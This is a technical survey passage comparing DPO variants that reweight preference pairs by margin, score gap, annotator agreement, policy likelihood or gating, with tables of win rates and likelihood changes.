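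The drawback of subtracting the average margin is that the average rises as training succeeds, so a pair with a below-average margin gets a negative z even if the policy ranks its responses as the label does. With the assumed starting weights, every pair more than 0.57 standard deviations below the average has a larger weight on the flipped state than on the clean one. If the margins are normally distributed, that is 28% of the pairs, however few labels are wrong. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, the flipped state had the largest weight for 26% of the pairs, although they had swapped the labels of only 5%. Labelling errors already in UltraFeedback may explain part of the difference.

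### Which parts of PLC-DPO matter

Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model once for each version. The scores are average win rates against ordinary DPO, so 50% means no improvement.

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.97% |
| No tied state | 57.56% |
| No standardised margin | 57.52% |
| Down-weighting only | 53.42% |
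| No flipped state | 51.62% |
| No warm-up and no confidence gate | 48.93% |

Relabelling appears to add 5.6 points to what down-weighting achieves. The version without a flipped state is less informative, because the algebra predicts a result close to 50%. When the margin is negative, the tied state pushes in the same direction as the clean state and just as strongly, so this version treats contradicted pairs exactly as DPO does.

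The last row removes two safeguards at once, the warm-up and the gate. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the warm-up but keeping the gate gave a win rate of 57.9%, close to the default's 58.3%. The gate therefore probably provides most of the protection, unless the smaller model needs the warm-up more.

The averages cover four test sets, which Cho and colleagues picked because the full method shows the clearest trend on them. The full method lost to DPO on two of the sets left out, scoring 42.5% on MT-Bench and 45.8% on HH-RLHF. One of the four, Vicuna, has only 80 prompts, and in another test DPO's score on it had a standard deviation of 7.8 points across random seeds. The gaps of about 1.4 points for the tied state and the standardised margin are too small to interpret.

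The tied state looks weak in other tests too. Cho and colleagues applied a trained model to 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, the dataset with several human judgements per pair. The average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs on which the annotators all agreed, 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where a tie was the most common verdict. This is the right order, and with this many pairs it is very unlikely to be chance, but the averages span less than two percentage points. At the method's maximum strength, that difference changes a pair's coefficient by less than 0.02. Pairs most often judged a tie still have, on average, 90% of their weight on the two states in which one response is better.

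PLC-DPO seems to help when a dataset contains many ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO trained on the same data was 68.5%, up from 58.3% with no pairs replaced. The tied state can explain little of this gain, because a model trained on clean data gave the equal-score pairs an average tie weight of 0.094, against 0.084 for the others. The flip weight differed more, at 0.194 against 0.127, so most of the help with ties seems to come from the flipped state, which cancels part of the label's effect.

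### When the policy confirms its own errors

All these methods except Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K use the policy being trained to assess its own training labels. Every margin starts at zero, so what the policy learns first determines which labels look wrong, and giving those labels less weight reinforces what it has learned.

Suppose 60% of the labels on pairs about winter favour the distance explanation. DPO would settle on a mild, 60% preference for this wrong answer. A method that reverses contradicted labels could also flip the other 40%, so that nearly all the labels used in training favour the wrong answer. The sigmoid loss can also produce a strong preference for the wrong answer, because it keeps increasing the margin in favour of whichever response has the majority of labels.

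Cho and colleagues give several replies. The warm-up delays corrections until the policy has learned something, and the gate holds back uncertain ones. As a result, the first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction. The reference model is also frozen, so the margin measures only what has changed since preference training began. A misconception that the model already had therefore does not by itself count as evidence against a correct label, though misconceptions learned from the preference data do.

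With 20% of pairs swapped at random, the routing's 73% success rate at telling a swapped pair from an untouched one is an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.73. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left it at that level. The average flip weight was 0.473 for swapped pairs and 0.197 for untouched ones. Untouched pairs are four times as numerous, so they still receive about 62% of the total flip weight.

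Some of that weight may be deserved. On 8,000 held-out pairs from the original data, the flip weight predicted where a separate reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUROC of 0.78. But that reward model was also the judge in most of the evaluations. If the policy and the reward model share a bias, such as one towards longer answers, it would raise both the AUROC and the win rates.

Random flips are also easier to detect than flips on hard pairs. In a second test, Cho and colleagues swapped labels on hard pairs, and the AUROC was 0.29 with 5% of pairs swapped, 0.37 with 10%, 0.49 with 20% and 0.59 with 30%. At 5%, the swapped pairs had an average flip weight of 0.07 and the untouched ones 0.28, so the method treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the right ones. A likely reason is that the policy contradicts the correct label on a hard pair, so swapping the label makes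 it agree with the policy and the pair looks clean. The objection predicts this failure, and the safeguards did not prevent it.

A rerun by another team casts doubt on the random case as well. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with PLC-DPO's own code and settings for two epochs on about 20,000 pairs, then recomputed the routing from the final model. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, the flipped pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of the weight on reversed labels, as random routing would give. The two results may be compatible, because Cho and colleagues computed their figure over the course of training, and a policy that has fitted the flipped labels by the end of training could no longer be used to identify them.

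The same paper proposes an alternative, RW-DPO, which replaces 1 − ε in UDPO's loss with a separate reliability w for each pair. A penalty on −log w keeps w at exactly 1 unless the policy clearly contradicts the label. RW-DPO scales the margin but does not subtract the average, so a pair whose margin is merely below average keeps its full weight. Between 26% and 51% of its correction went to flipped pairs, roughly twice the chance level, but the two methods had almost the same average win rate against DPO trained on clean labels, 54.1% and 54.0%.

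If a method that apparently does not find flipped pairs performs as well as one that does, finding them cannot be the main reason for the gain. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. One possible explanation is that both reduce the influence of pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels, and that on UltraFeedback this helps whether the labels are wrong or the pairs are just too hard, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

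No refinement of the formula can get round a basic limit, which the RW-DPO paper also proves. Suppose the true margin d of a pair is known exactly, and a flipped label is as likely as a correct one. The best possible guess from a single label is still wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This error rate is 5% at a true margin of 3 and 12% at 2. For a mild 60% preference it is 40%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of about log n. For 60,000 pairs that is about 11, which corresponds to a preference of more than 99.99%. More labels per pair would overcome this limit, but a better formula for the margin would not.

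Margin-based weights become more accurate as training continues, but the policy also has more opportunity to memorise the labelling errors. In the RW-DPO experiments, between 17% and 42% of the pairs flagged after one epoch had flipped labels, depending on the flip rate, compared with 24% to 50% after two epochs.

### The case for learning more from contradicted labels

HyPO, from February 2026, argues the opposite, that models should learn more from pairs where the reference model prefers the rejected response. RAPPO would presumably drop some of these pairs.

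DPO tends to stop learning too early from pairs where the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. An implicit reward margin of 3 cuts the gradient coefficient to about 0.05, even if the policy still strongly favours the rejected response. Down-weighting methods do not fix this, because they further reduce a coefficient that is already too small to correct the ranking.

The right choice depends on whether the label or the reference model is more likely to be wrong. A reference model's preference is weak evidence against a label, because every extra token lowers a response's log-likelihood, so the model tends to assign a higher likelihood to the shorter response regardless of quality. For programs that have passed their tests, or solutions with a checked answer, the label should take precedence and HyPO's advice makes sense. On crowdsourced or AI-judged pairs, following that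 advice would also train the model harder on the pairs with flipped labels.

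## Weights from quality scores, annotator agreement and policy likelihood

Weighting pairs by the margin can reinforce the policy's mistakes. Other methods use the scores that a judge or reward model gives the two responses, how likely the policy is to generate them, or how much annotators agree. Not all of this evidence indicates whether a label is correct.

### Weighting by the score gap

Many datasets record a score for each response, and a binary label discards the size of the difference. Chang, Sun and colleagues, in *GapPO*, use it as the pair's weight:

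w = |score(chosen) − score(rejected)|

In one example, a clear pair has scores of 4.8 and 1.2, and a close pair has scores of 3.2 and 2.9. The weights are the score differences, 3.6 and 0.3, so the clear pair counts twelve times as much. DPO gives both pairs a coefficient of 0.50 at the first step and may later favour the close one. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), which is not about language models, gives an example of this. If a model assigns the correct ranking a probability of 50% on a pair with a large reward gap and 8% on a pair with a negligible one, the DPO coefficients are 0.50 and 0.92, so the pair with the negligible gap gets the larger update.

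Gap weights reduce the effect of label noise if most errors occur on close pairs. For example, if half the pairs have a gap of 3.6 and 2% wrong labels, and the other half have a gap of 0.3 and 30% wrong labels, then pairs with wrong labels make up 16% of the data but only 4% of GapPO's total weight. Weighting by the absolute gap leaves each pair's target margin unchanged, as does any weight that ignores which response was chosen.

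Chang and colleagues trained three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured how well each model's implicit rewards matched the annotations. GapPO beat four DPO variants, including SimPO, but a model that had learned the annotator's errors would also do well on this measure.

### MADPO and the opposite view of close pairs

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, treats close pairs as the informative ones and very clear pairs as a source of overfitting. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference data. Let h be that model's reward for the chosen response minus its reward for the rejected one, so that h is negative when the reward model contradicts the label. A threshold τ separates close pairs from clear ones, and a multiplier c falls as the gap grows:

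c(h) = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + K e^(λ(h − τ))), where K = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)

The multiplier is exactly 1 at the threshold, up to c_max below it and down to c_min above it. The constant λ sets how sharply it changes. The pair's weight is

w = σ(c(|h|) × h) / σ(h) if h > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise

Unlike GapPO's weight, this one depends on the label, so it moves the target margin. If the close pair's gap of 0.3 is used as the reward model's margin, with c_max = 4, c_min = 0, λ = 1 and τ = 2, a label that agrees with the reward model gets a weight of 1.19 and one that disagrees gets 0.74. The target margin rises from 0.30 to 0.78, which turns a 57% preference into a 68% one. This shift is deliberate, but it goes in the wrong direction when the pair really is ambiguous.

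Rho's cap on weights limits how much it damps clear pairs. For the clear pair, c is 0.25, which would lower the target from 3.6 to 0.91 without the cap. That reduction would require a weight of about 11 for a label that contradicts the reward model. Rho caps this weight at 1 to keep the gradients stable, so the target falls only to 3.29. The weight of a label that agrees with the reward model never drops below one half, so damping cannot lower any target by more than log 2, or 0.69.

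The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 97,712 TL;DR pairs and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. MADPO's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Against the model before preference training, DPO led by 42 to 45 points, damping alone by 48 to 52, and amplification alone by 80 to 83.

Rho attributes the large effect of amplification to informative close pairs. But the effect may come largely from discarding labels that disagree with the reward model, because the formula caps weights at 2 but can reduce the weight of such labels almost to zero. With c_max = 4 and τ = 7, which Rho used in a test of gradient stability, and the same c_min and λ as before, a label that the reward model contradicts by 3.6 gets a weight below 0.0001. If the reward model contradicts a label by more than 7, the weight returns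 to 1, so the most strongly contradicted labels are not down-weighted.

The choice of β may also explain part of the gain. Multiplying a pair's target by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Rho tuned β between 0.01 and 0.1 for every method, so DPO's β could not go below 0.01, but MADPO with c_max = 4 could have the same effect on close pairs as DPO with β = 0.0025. With β fixed at 0.1 and c_max at 2, MADPO led the initial model by 39 points, slightly less than tuned DPO did.

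MADPO grew out of a method that changes β for a whole batch. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set

β_batch = β₀ × [1 + α(M − M₀)]

where M is the batch's average DPO margin, M₀ is a running average of it and α sets the strength. (The same two lead authors proposed Dr. DPO.) With a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the original HH-RLHF pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with a small model's output, which widened the gap, a higher β helped. They found that a separate β for each pair made training unstable, so they averaged over the batch and sampled mainly pairs with margins near M₀. Rho objects that a batch mixes close and clear pairs, and that β turns negative if α(M − M₀) falls below −1.

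### Uni-DPO and two weights at once

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, found that clear pairs are often ones the policy has already learned, and that stressing them by quality alone led to overfitting. They multiply a quality weight by a fit weight:

w_quality = σ(η × [score(chosen) − score(rejected)])

w_fit = σ(−u)^γ, where u = β × [ℓ(chosen) − ℓ(rejected)] − τ_ref

Here ℓ is the policy's average log-likelihood per token, and the settings appear to be η = 0.7 and γ = 3. The fit weight does not use the reference model. An earlier version used the DPO margin, which made training unstable by pushing the policy to widen gaps that were already wide in the reference model.

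The table applies all three methods to the two pairs, using the MADPO settings from the first example and assuming that each label agrees with the scores.

| Weight | Clear pair (4.8 and 1.2) | Close pair (3.2 and 2.9) | Clear ÷ close |
|---|---|---|---|
| GapPO | 3.6 | 0.3 | 12 |
| MADPO, τ = 2 | 0.73 | 1.19 | 0.6 |
| Uni-DPO, quality weight only | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| Uni-DPO, u = 0 on both pairs | 0.116 | 0.069 | 1.7 |
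| Uni-DPO, u = 1 on the clear pair and 0 on the close one | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.3 |

GapPO and MADPO treat pairs with a small gap differently, and there are reasons for both approaches. A small gap makes the label less trustworthy, which is a reason to train on the pair less. But it can also mark a fine distinction that the policy has yet to learn, which is a reason to train on the pair more. Scores alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, and earlier studies also reach conflicting conclusions about which gaps are informative.

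Uni-DPO's weights reflect both possibilities, but not equally. Its quality weight is 0.5 for a tie and cannot exceed 1, so it changes the relative weight of two correctly ordered pairs by at most a factor of two. In the example with 16% wrong labels, it would reduce the wrong labels' share of the weight only to 12%. But the fit weight is about 400 times as large at u = −2 as at u = 2. Once u is 0.3 higher on the clear pair than on the close one, the close pair gets more weight. In practice, Uni-DPO mostly gives more weight to pairs that the policy fits badly, which is the reverse of Dr. DPO's rule.

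Both weights nevertheless seem to help. Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had previously been through only supervised fine-tuning. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 15.5% with DPO, 19.4% with SimPO and 23.8% with Uni-DPO. Uni-DPO's win rate fell to 19.7% without the quality weight and 22.1% without the fit weight. It fell to 5.2% without length normalisation, which ordinary DPO lacks, so comparing Uni-DPO with DPO is a poor test of the weights. Uni-DPO also adds a small supervised term when a chosen response with a quality score of at least 3.2 has become less likely than under the reference model. Without that term, the win rate was 22.4%.

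### When the outside scorer is wrong

In UltraFeedback, the same scores usually determine both a pair's gap and its label, so a wide gap is not independent evidence that the label is right. A judge with the same misconception about winter might give the distance explanation 4.8 and the tilt explanation 1.2. GapPO would then weight this pair twelve times as heavily as the close one. If the policy favours the tilt explanation, with u at −2, Uni-DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.93 × 0.68 = 0.63, many times the weight it gives a correctly labelled pair that the policy already fits.

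A separate reward model is more independent but may be less accurate on the responses it has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model fitted to one model's responses is generally not the best fit for another model's responses, even with unlimited data. This is because the reward model can only approximate human preferences, and the best approximation depends on which responses it covers. The paper studies reinforcement learning, where the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data, but the same problem arises when a reward model trained on other models' responses scores an offline dataset.

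Rho avoids that shift by training the reward model on the same pairs that it weights, but loses some of the independence. If the reward model memorises a wrong label, h is positive and the label gets full weight. Training on half the data and scoring the other half, as Gao and colleagues did to measure difficulty, would prevent this for isolated errors, but not for an error repeated throughout the dataset.

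Rho also proves a bound on how far errors in the reward model can change the loss. It offers little practical reassurance. One of its two terms does not shrink with more data, and the other contains the factor

2 + e^(4a) + e^(−4a)

where a is the largest reward in absolute value. A margin of 7 requires a to be at least 3.5, which makes the factor about 1.2 million.

Better scores do help, but mostly by improving the preference labels rather than the weights. When Peng and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's original annotations with GPT-4o's, Uni-DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 23.9% to 30.7%. SimPO, which does not weight pairs by score, gained almost as much, rising from 23.4% to 29.3%. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the length-controlled win rates of both methods fell.

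### Weighting by the policy's likelihood

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead addresses the problem that offline datasets contain responses the current policy would almost never write. If we sampled pairs from that policy and kept only those the dataset has labelled, each pair would appear in proportion to π(chosen) × π(rejected). WPO weights each pair's DPO loss by a version of this product, and treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient.

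The probability of a whole response is too small to use directly, so WPO takes the geometric mean over its tokens. It also corrects for prompts on which the policy is unsure of everything, including its own answers. At each position it divides the token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy, which is the sum of the squared probabilities:

w(y) = geometric mean over tokens of [p(token) / sum of p² over the vocabulary]

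This sum also appears in the formula for squeezing. It was 0.435 in the one-word winter example, so "tilt" gets a weight of 0.60/0.435 = 1.38, while "sunlight" gets 0.57, "distance" 0.23 and "wind" 0.11.

The pair's coefficient becomes

w(chosen) × w(rejected) × σ(−m)

The factor w(rejected) shrinks negative steps on unlikely responses, whereas DPO's own coefficient doesn't account for how unlikely a response is. One full step against "wind" raised the probability of "tilt" by almost 11 percentage points. A step 0.11 times as large raises it by about 1.5 points.

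The protection is much weaker for long responses. A 250-token response with a log-likelihood of −100 has a geometric mean token probability of 67%, and one with −400 has 20%. The second response is e^300 times less likely, but its weight is only 3.3 times smaller before the correction for uncertainty.

Zhou and colleagues trained each model five times. On UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.4 points across runs. WPO should have had less to correct when the data included the models' own responses. Its gain shrank from 5.6 to 1.6 points for Llama, but for Mistral it was 4.1 points, compared with 3.8 on UltraFeedback.

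Weighting pairs by w(rejected) alone worked about as well as the full product, but weighting them by w(chosen) alone did worse than DPO in most settings. These results support the view that the harm comes from pushing down unlikely rejected responses. They are also evidence against giving a good answer less weight just because the policy would not have written it.

Weighting by policy likelihood does not identify wrong labels. The full product stays the same when the two responses are swapped, so a pair gets the same weight whether its label is correct or flipped. Using w(rejected) alone gives more weight to labels that reject the more likely response. With "tilt" at 60% and "distance" at 10%, a label that rejects "tilt" gets six times the weight of one that rejects "distance". If those probabilities stayed fixed, the target for a 90% preference for "tilt" would fall from 2.20 to 0.41.

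The theory behind WPO also has a gap. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a proper correction divides a response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the source model, which produced the data. Leaving out the division, as WPO does, is correct only if the source model was equally likely to produce every response. Otherwise, responses that the source model often produced count too much, because they are already common in the data.

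In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model to prefer real recordings to its own output, and their results suggest that WPO's protection is limited. Average log-likelihood on the recordings fell by 0.348 per token with DPO and by 0.295 with WPO. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong from about 5% with either method to about 30% with DPO and 26% with WPO. The rejected responses came from the model itself, so they started out likely and gave WPO little basis for weakening the update. *AdaDPO* also computes per-pair coefficients from the policy's generation probabilities, aiming to stop DPO from suppressing rejected responses faster than it promotes chosen ones.

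### Weighting by annotator agreement

When several people label the same pair, their agreement is evidence that the label is correct, and it doesn't depend on the policy or a scorer. If three annotators each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, a unanimous label is wrong in 1.5% of cases and a two-to-one majority in 20%. One simple weight is the majority's share minus the minority's, which is 1 for a unanimous pair and 1/3 for a two-to-one split. HelpSteer3 went further and discarded pairs on which judgements differed widely.

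This calculation assumes that one response is better and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. When people's values differ, the split accurately records their preferences. Most of the disagreement in MultiPref, for example, was a matter of taste. In such cases, low weights remove the pairs with minority views, and majority voting has already erased the minority's labels from the remaining pairs.

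More recent evidence comes mostly from classification. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators marked each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the posts. In the test set, 43% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive.

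The annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. If careless reading caused the disagreements, annotators who disagreed should have highlighted different words. But when two annotators disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, their highlights overlapped about as much as when they agreed (0.59 against 0.57, on a scale where 1 means identical). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. This is consistent with annotators having different thresholds for calling a post hateful, although noise can't be ruled out with only three labels per post. Muhumuza and colleagues describe the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

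In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected judgments that are closer to preference data, but did not train a model. Twenty participants in Malaysia judged whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses won majority approval, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most judges accepted. For example, Malaysia's year of independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

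The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each rating had been an independent random draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more winners. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that their acceptances reflected coherent views. Two acceptable responses can also differ in quality, and DPO learns from which one people prefer.

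### Ways to keep legitimate disagreement

In DPO, a low weight can protect a minority's preference. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A, 30% prefer B, and the dataset records only the majority's choice. At full weight, DPO keeps pushing B down for as long as training continues, and a low weight slows that push. But if the initial model already favours A, a low weight can hurt the minority, because the pair could have been used to record that many people prefer B.

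| Treatment of the 70–30 pair | Target margin in favour of A |
|---|---|
| Majority label, any positive weight | no limit |
| Weight of zero | none; other pairs decide |
| Soft label of 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Minimise the loss of the worse-off group | 0 |

A **soft label** gives the share of annotators who chose each option, instead of only the majority's choice. Training DPO on soft labels amounts to cDPO with each pair's smoothing rate set to the share of annotators who disagreed with the recorded choice. On HateXplain, soft labels did not improve accuracy on disputed posts (57.7%, against 57.9% with majority labels), but they lowered the classifier's average confidence when it confused hateful and offensive posts from 0.71 to 0.65. Accuracy counts only one answer as right, so it is a poor test of whether a model reflects both views among annotators.

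With soft labels, the margin reflects how annotators split, but the policy's output probabilities can be much more lopsided. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the margin is 0.85. At β = 0.1, that margin multiplies the odds of A over B by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. If the two responses started out equally likely, the policy would almost never produce B, even though 30% of annotators prefer it. The odds would match the annotators' split only at β = 1.

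**Group-aware objectives** keep a separate loss or reward for each group. MaxMin-RLHF (2024), cited by Chua and colleagues, improves the outcome for the worst-off group. If two groups hold firm and opposite preferences on one pair, the larger of their two losses is smallest at a margin of zero, whatever the sizes of the groups, so for that pair alone the result is the same as dropping it. The approach helps more when groups care about different pairs, because averaging would give a small group's pairs little weight. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, also treats conflicting preferences as separate objectives and combines their gradients.

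The third option is to **separate error from disagreement** before setting weights. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue that this distinction depends on the question. If annotators are counting the words in a document, disagreement is error. If they are judging whether a remark is sexist, disagreement reflects their experiences and beliefs, and researchers should keep it. For such questions, they recommend reducing error with practice rounds, short tasks and pilot studies, but not with stricter and stricter definitions. One study of television violence used strict definitions to achieve high agreement, but it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

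By this test, weighting by annotator agreement suits the winter question but not the prompt in OLMo 2's data about a poem mocking a public figure. A dataset that mixes both kinds of prompt needs a separate weighting rule for each. The policy's margin is a poor basis for choosing between the rules, since PLC-DPO's tie weights were nearly constant on MultiPref.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses a statistical model to separate careless answers from real disagreement between groups, again for classification labels. Older models of annotators assume that each item has one true label and treat people who often depart from it as unreliable. RE-PO estimates reliability in much the same way, so it would give a low value to someone who consistently holds a minority view. NUTMEG instead allows each group its own true label for each item. It assumes that annotators either give their group's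 label or answer carelessly, and it estimates how often each person is careless.

In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, the older methods recovered the minority's labels less accurately as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of those labels. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, the older model it most resembles. Raising the rate of careless answers from zero to 25% lowered NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's labels by about 4%.

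The simulations match NUTMEG's assumption that everyone in a group has the same true opinion, which is not the case in real groups. Each item had only five labels, so about a third of items would have had no minority annotator. To use the method, researchers must know or infer each annotator's group. UltraFeedback has no annotator groups to compare because GPT-4 is its only judge.

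## Weights on the rejected response alone and on single tokens

A weight on the whole pair scales both the push up on the chosen response and the push down on the rejected one in the DPO update. Suppose the chosen response explains well why winter is cold, and the rejected one is a string of words the policy would almost never write. The push up should then be strong and the push down weak, but a low pair weight weakens both. A pair weight also applies equally to every token in a response. A rejected response might correctly say that the Earth's axis is tilted, but then claim that winter is cold because the Earth is further from the Sun. Only the claim about distance is wrong, yet DPO gives the tokens in both claims the same coefficient.

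### Limits that apply to every pair

The simplest change is to shrink the rejected term by a constant. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use the loss

L = −log σ(β × [gain(chosen) − f × gain(rejected)])

where f is slightly below 1 and is the same for every pair at a given step. They blame likelihood displacement on pairs with similar responses. In one UltraFeedback pair that they print, both responses are the single word "Female."

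Their theorem compares one step of this method with one step of DPO. The chosen response's log-likelihood ends up higher by an amount proportional to

(1 − f) × ∇log π(chosen) · ∇log π(rejected)

This amount is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, as they did for 71% of UltraFeedback test pairs with a Llama 3 8B model. The drawback is that the margin grows more slowly, which the theory predicted for 82% of pairs. The theorem assumes that both methods have the same pair coefficient, which is exactly true only at the first step.

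Two other methods set a target instead. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with

[gain(chosen) − gain(rejected) − 1/(2β)]²

At β = 0.1 the target difference is 5, and training reverses direction once a pair passes it. IPO still allows both likelihoods to fall together. Cal-DPO prevents this by keeping the DPO loss and adding a target for each response. At β = 0.1 the added terms are

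[gain(chosen) − 5]² + [gain(rejected) + 5]²

The second term resists any fall in the rejected response's likelihood below about 1/150 of its original value. None of these methods accounts for how unlikely the rejected response already is.

### Gate-DPO

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, replace the constant f with a gate g that depends on the rejected response's current probability:

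L = −log σ(β × [gain(chosen) − g × gain(rejected)]), where g = σ(α(s − τ))

The statistic s measures how likely the response is, τ is the value at which the gate is one half, and α = 50 sets how sharply it closes. Training treats g as a constant when it computes the gradient. There are two versions of s:

- The sequence gate uses the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, with τ = 0.10.
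- The token gate uses their 10th percentile, with τ = 0.005. This detects a few very unlikely tokens that an average would hide, but it still produces one gate for the whole response.

| Geometric mean token probability | Log-likelihood of 250 tokens | Sequence gate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −402 | 0.99 |
| 10% | −576 | 0.50 |
| 5% | −749 | 0.08 |

The sequence gate therefore barely changes the weight of most fluent text, but it is close to zero for text to which the policy assigns very low probability. The token gate is much flatter. Since s cannot be negative, g cannot fall below 0.44, and it is only 0.56 when the 10th percentile is 1%. For any response whose 10th percentile is lower than that, the token gate is close to a constant factor of one half.

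Gating multiplies the rejected response's gradient by g. It also slows the growth of the quantity inside the sigmoid, so the loss saturates later and the coefficient on both responses' gradients stays larger. Suppose the chosen response has a gain of 0, the rejected one has a gain of −30, and β is 0.1.

| Gate | Gated margin | Push on chosen response | Push on rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
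| 1 (DPO) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

At this point, a half-closed gate pushes the rejected response down about twice as hard as DPO does, because the slower saturation strengthens the push more than the gate weakens it. A nearly closed gate reduces that push a little and makes the upward push on the chosen response about nine times as strong, so training comes close to supervised fine-tuning on that response.

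Mouiche and Bahi measured the slower saturation. When they trained Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF, the average coefficient fell by 43.5% with DPO and by about 25% with either gate. Both gates slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

### What gating does to the probabilities

The main comparison uses Pythia-410M, trained on about 5,000 HH-RLHF pairs for five epochs. The table shows average changes in log-likelihood since supervised fine-tuning. The margin is the change for the chosen response minus the change for the rejected one, without the factor β. "Unrelated text" includes answers to other prompts and randomly shuffled words.

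| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence gate | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, token gate | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |
| Cal-DPO with sequence gate | 7.15 | +1.51 | −1.04 |

Gating reversed the fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses and nearly stopped the fall for unrelated text, but it also reduced the margin by about 40%. With DPO, the sequence built from the model's most likely tokens gained 5.85, as expected from the squeezing effect. A fall in the likelihood of shuffled words does no harm in itself, but it indicates how much probability is moving towards a few outputs.

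Cal-DPO is the most important comparison because it achieved most of the gates' improvement over DPO with fixed targets. The sequence gate did slightly better than Cal-DPO on all three measures, while the token gate did worse on unrelated text. A separate gate for each pair therefore adds less than it appears to when compared only with DPO. DPO-Shift changed little, and its margin grew slightly, although its theory predicts that the margin should shrink. IPO's average margin exceeded its target of 5.

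Ren's remedy of fine-tuning on both responses before DPO did not help the chosen responses in this test. They fell by 12.20, although unrelated text fell less than with ordinary DPO.

The size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate test of different values of τ, which Mouiche and Bahi describe as using the same training budget, the chosen responses changed by −4.84 log units with DPO and +3.50 with the default sequence gate. The gain is in the same direction in both tests, but the DPO figure differs by seven log units between two runs that should be comparable.

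DPO also causes little squeezing in some models. LLaMA-7B's chosen responses changed by only −0.06 with DPO on HH-RLHF and rose by 1.13 on UltraFeedback. Gating gave a positive change in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and it improved most on DPO where DPO had done the most damage. With the token gate, LLaMA-7B's rejected responses on HH-RLHF became slightly more likely (+0.08). Mouiche and Bahi attribute this to the chosen response's gradient, which can raise the likelihood of both responses when they are similar.

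### Whether gated models write better answers

The evidence on response quality is limited. Mouiche and Bahi generated answers to 30 UltraFeedback prompts with Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B, then asked GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 which of two answers was closer in meaning to a reference answer. Across 32 comparisons, models trained with a gate beat their ungated versions between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time.

With 30 prompts, the sampling error on each win rate is about 9 percentage points. All 32 rates are above 50%, but the comparisons share prompts and many answers, so they are far from independent. Running each comparison twice with the same random seeds added no prompts. The figures also don't quite match the procedure, since 60 verdicts without ties can't produce a rate of 52.0% or 68.7%.

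Closeness to a reference is also a weak measure of quality. For a prompt about how the sea looks from a beach, the DPO model wrote that the sea is flat and repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times. Its response still won because the gated model explained how to build a 3D model of the sea from a photograph.

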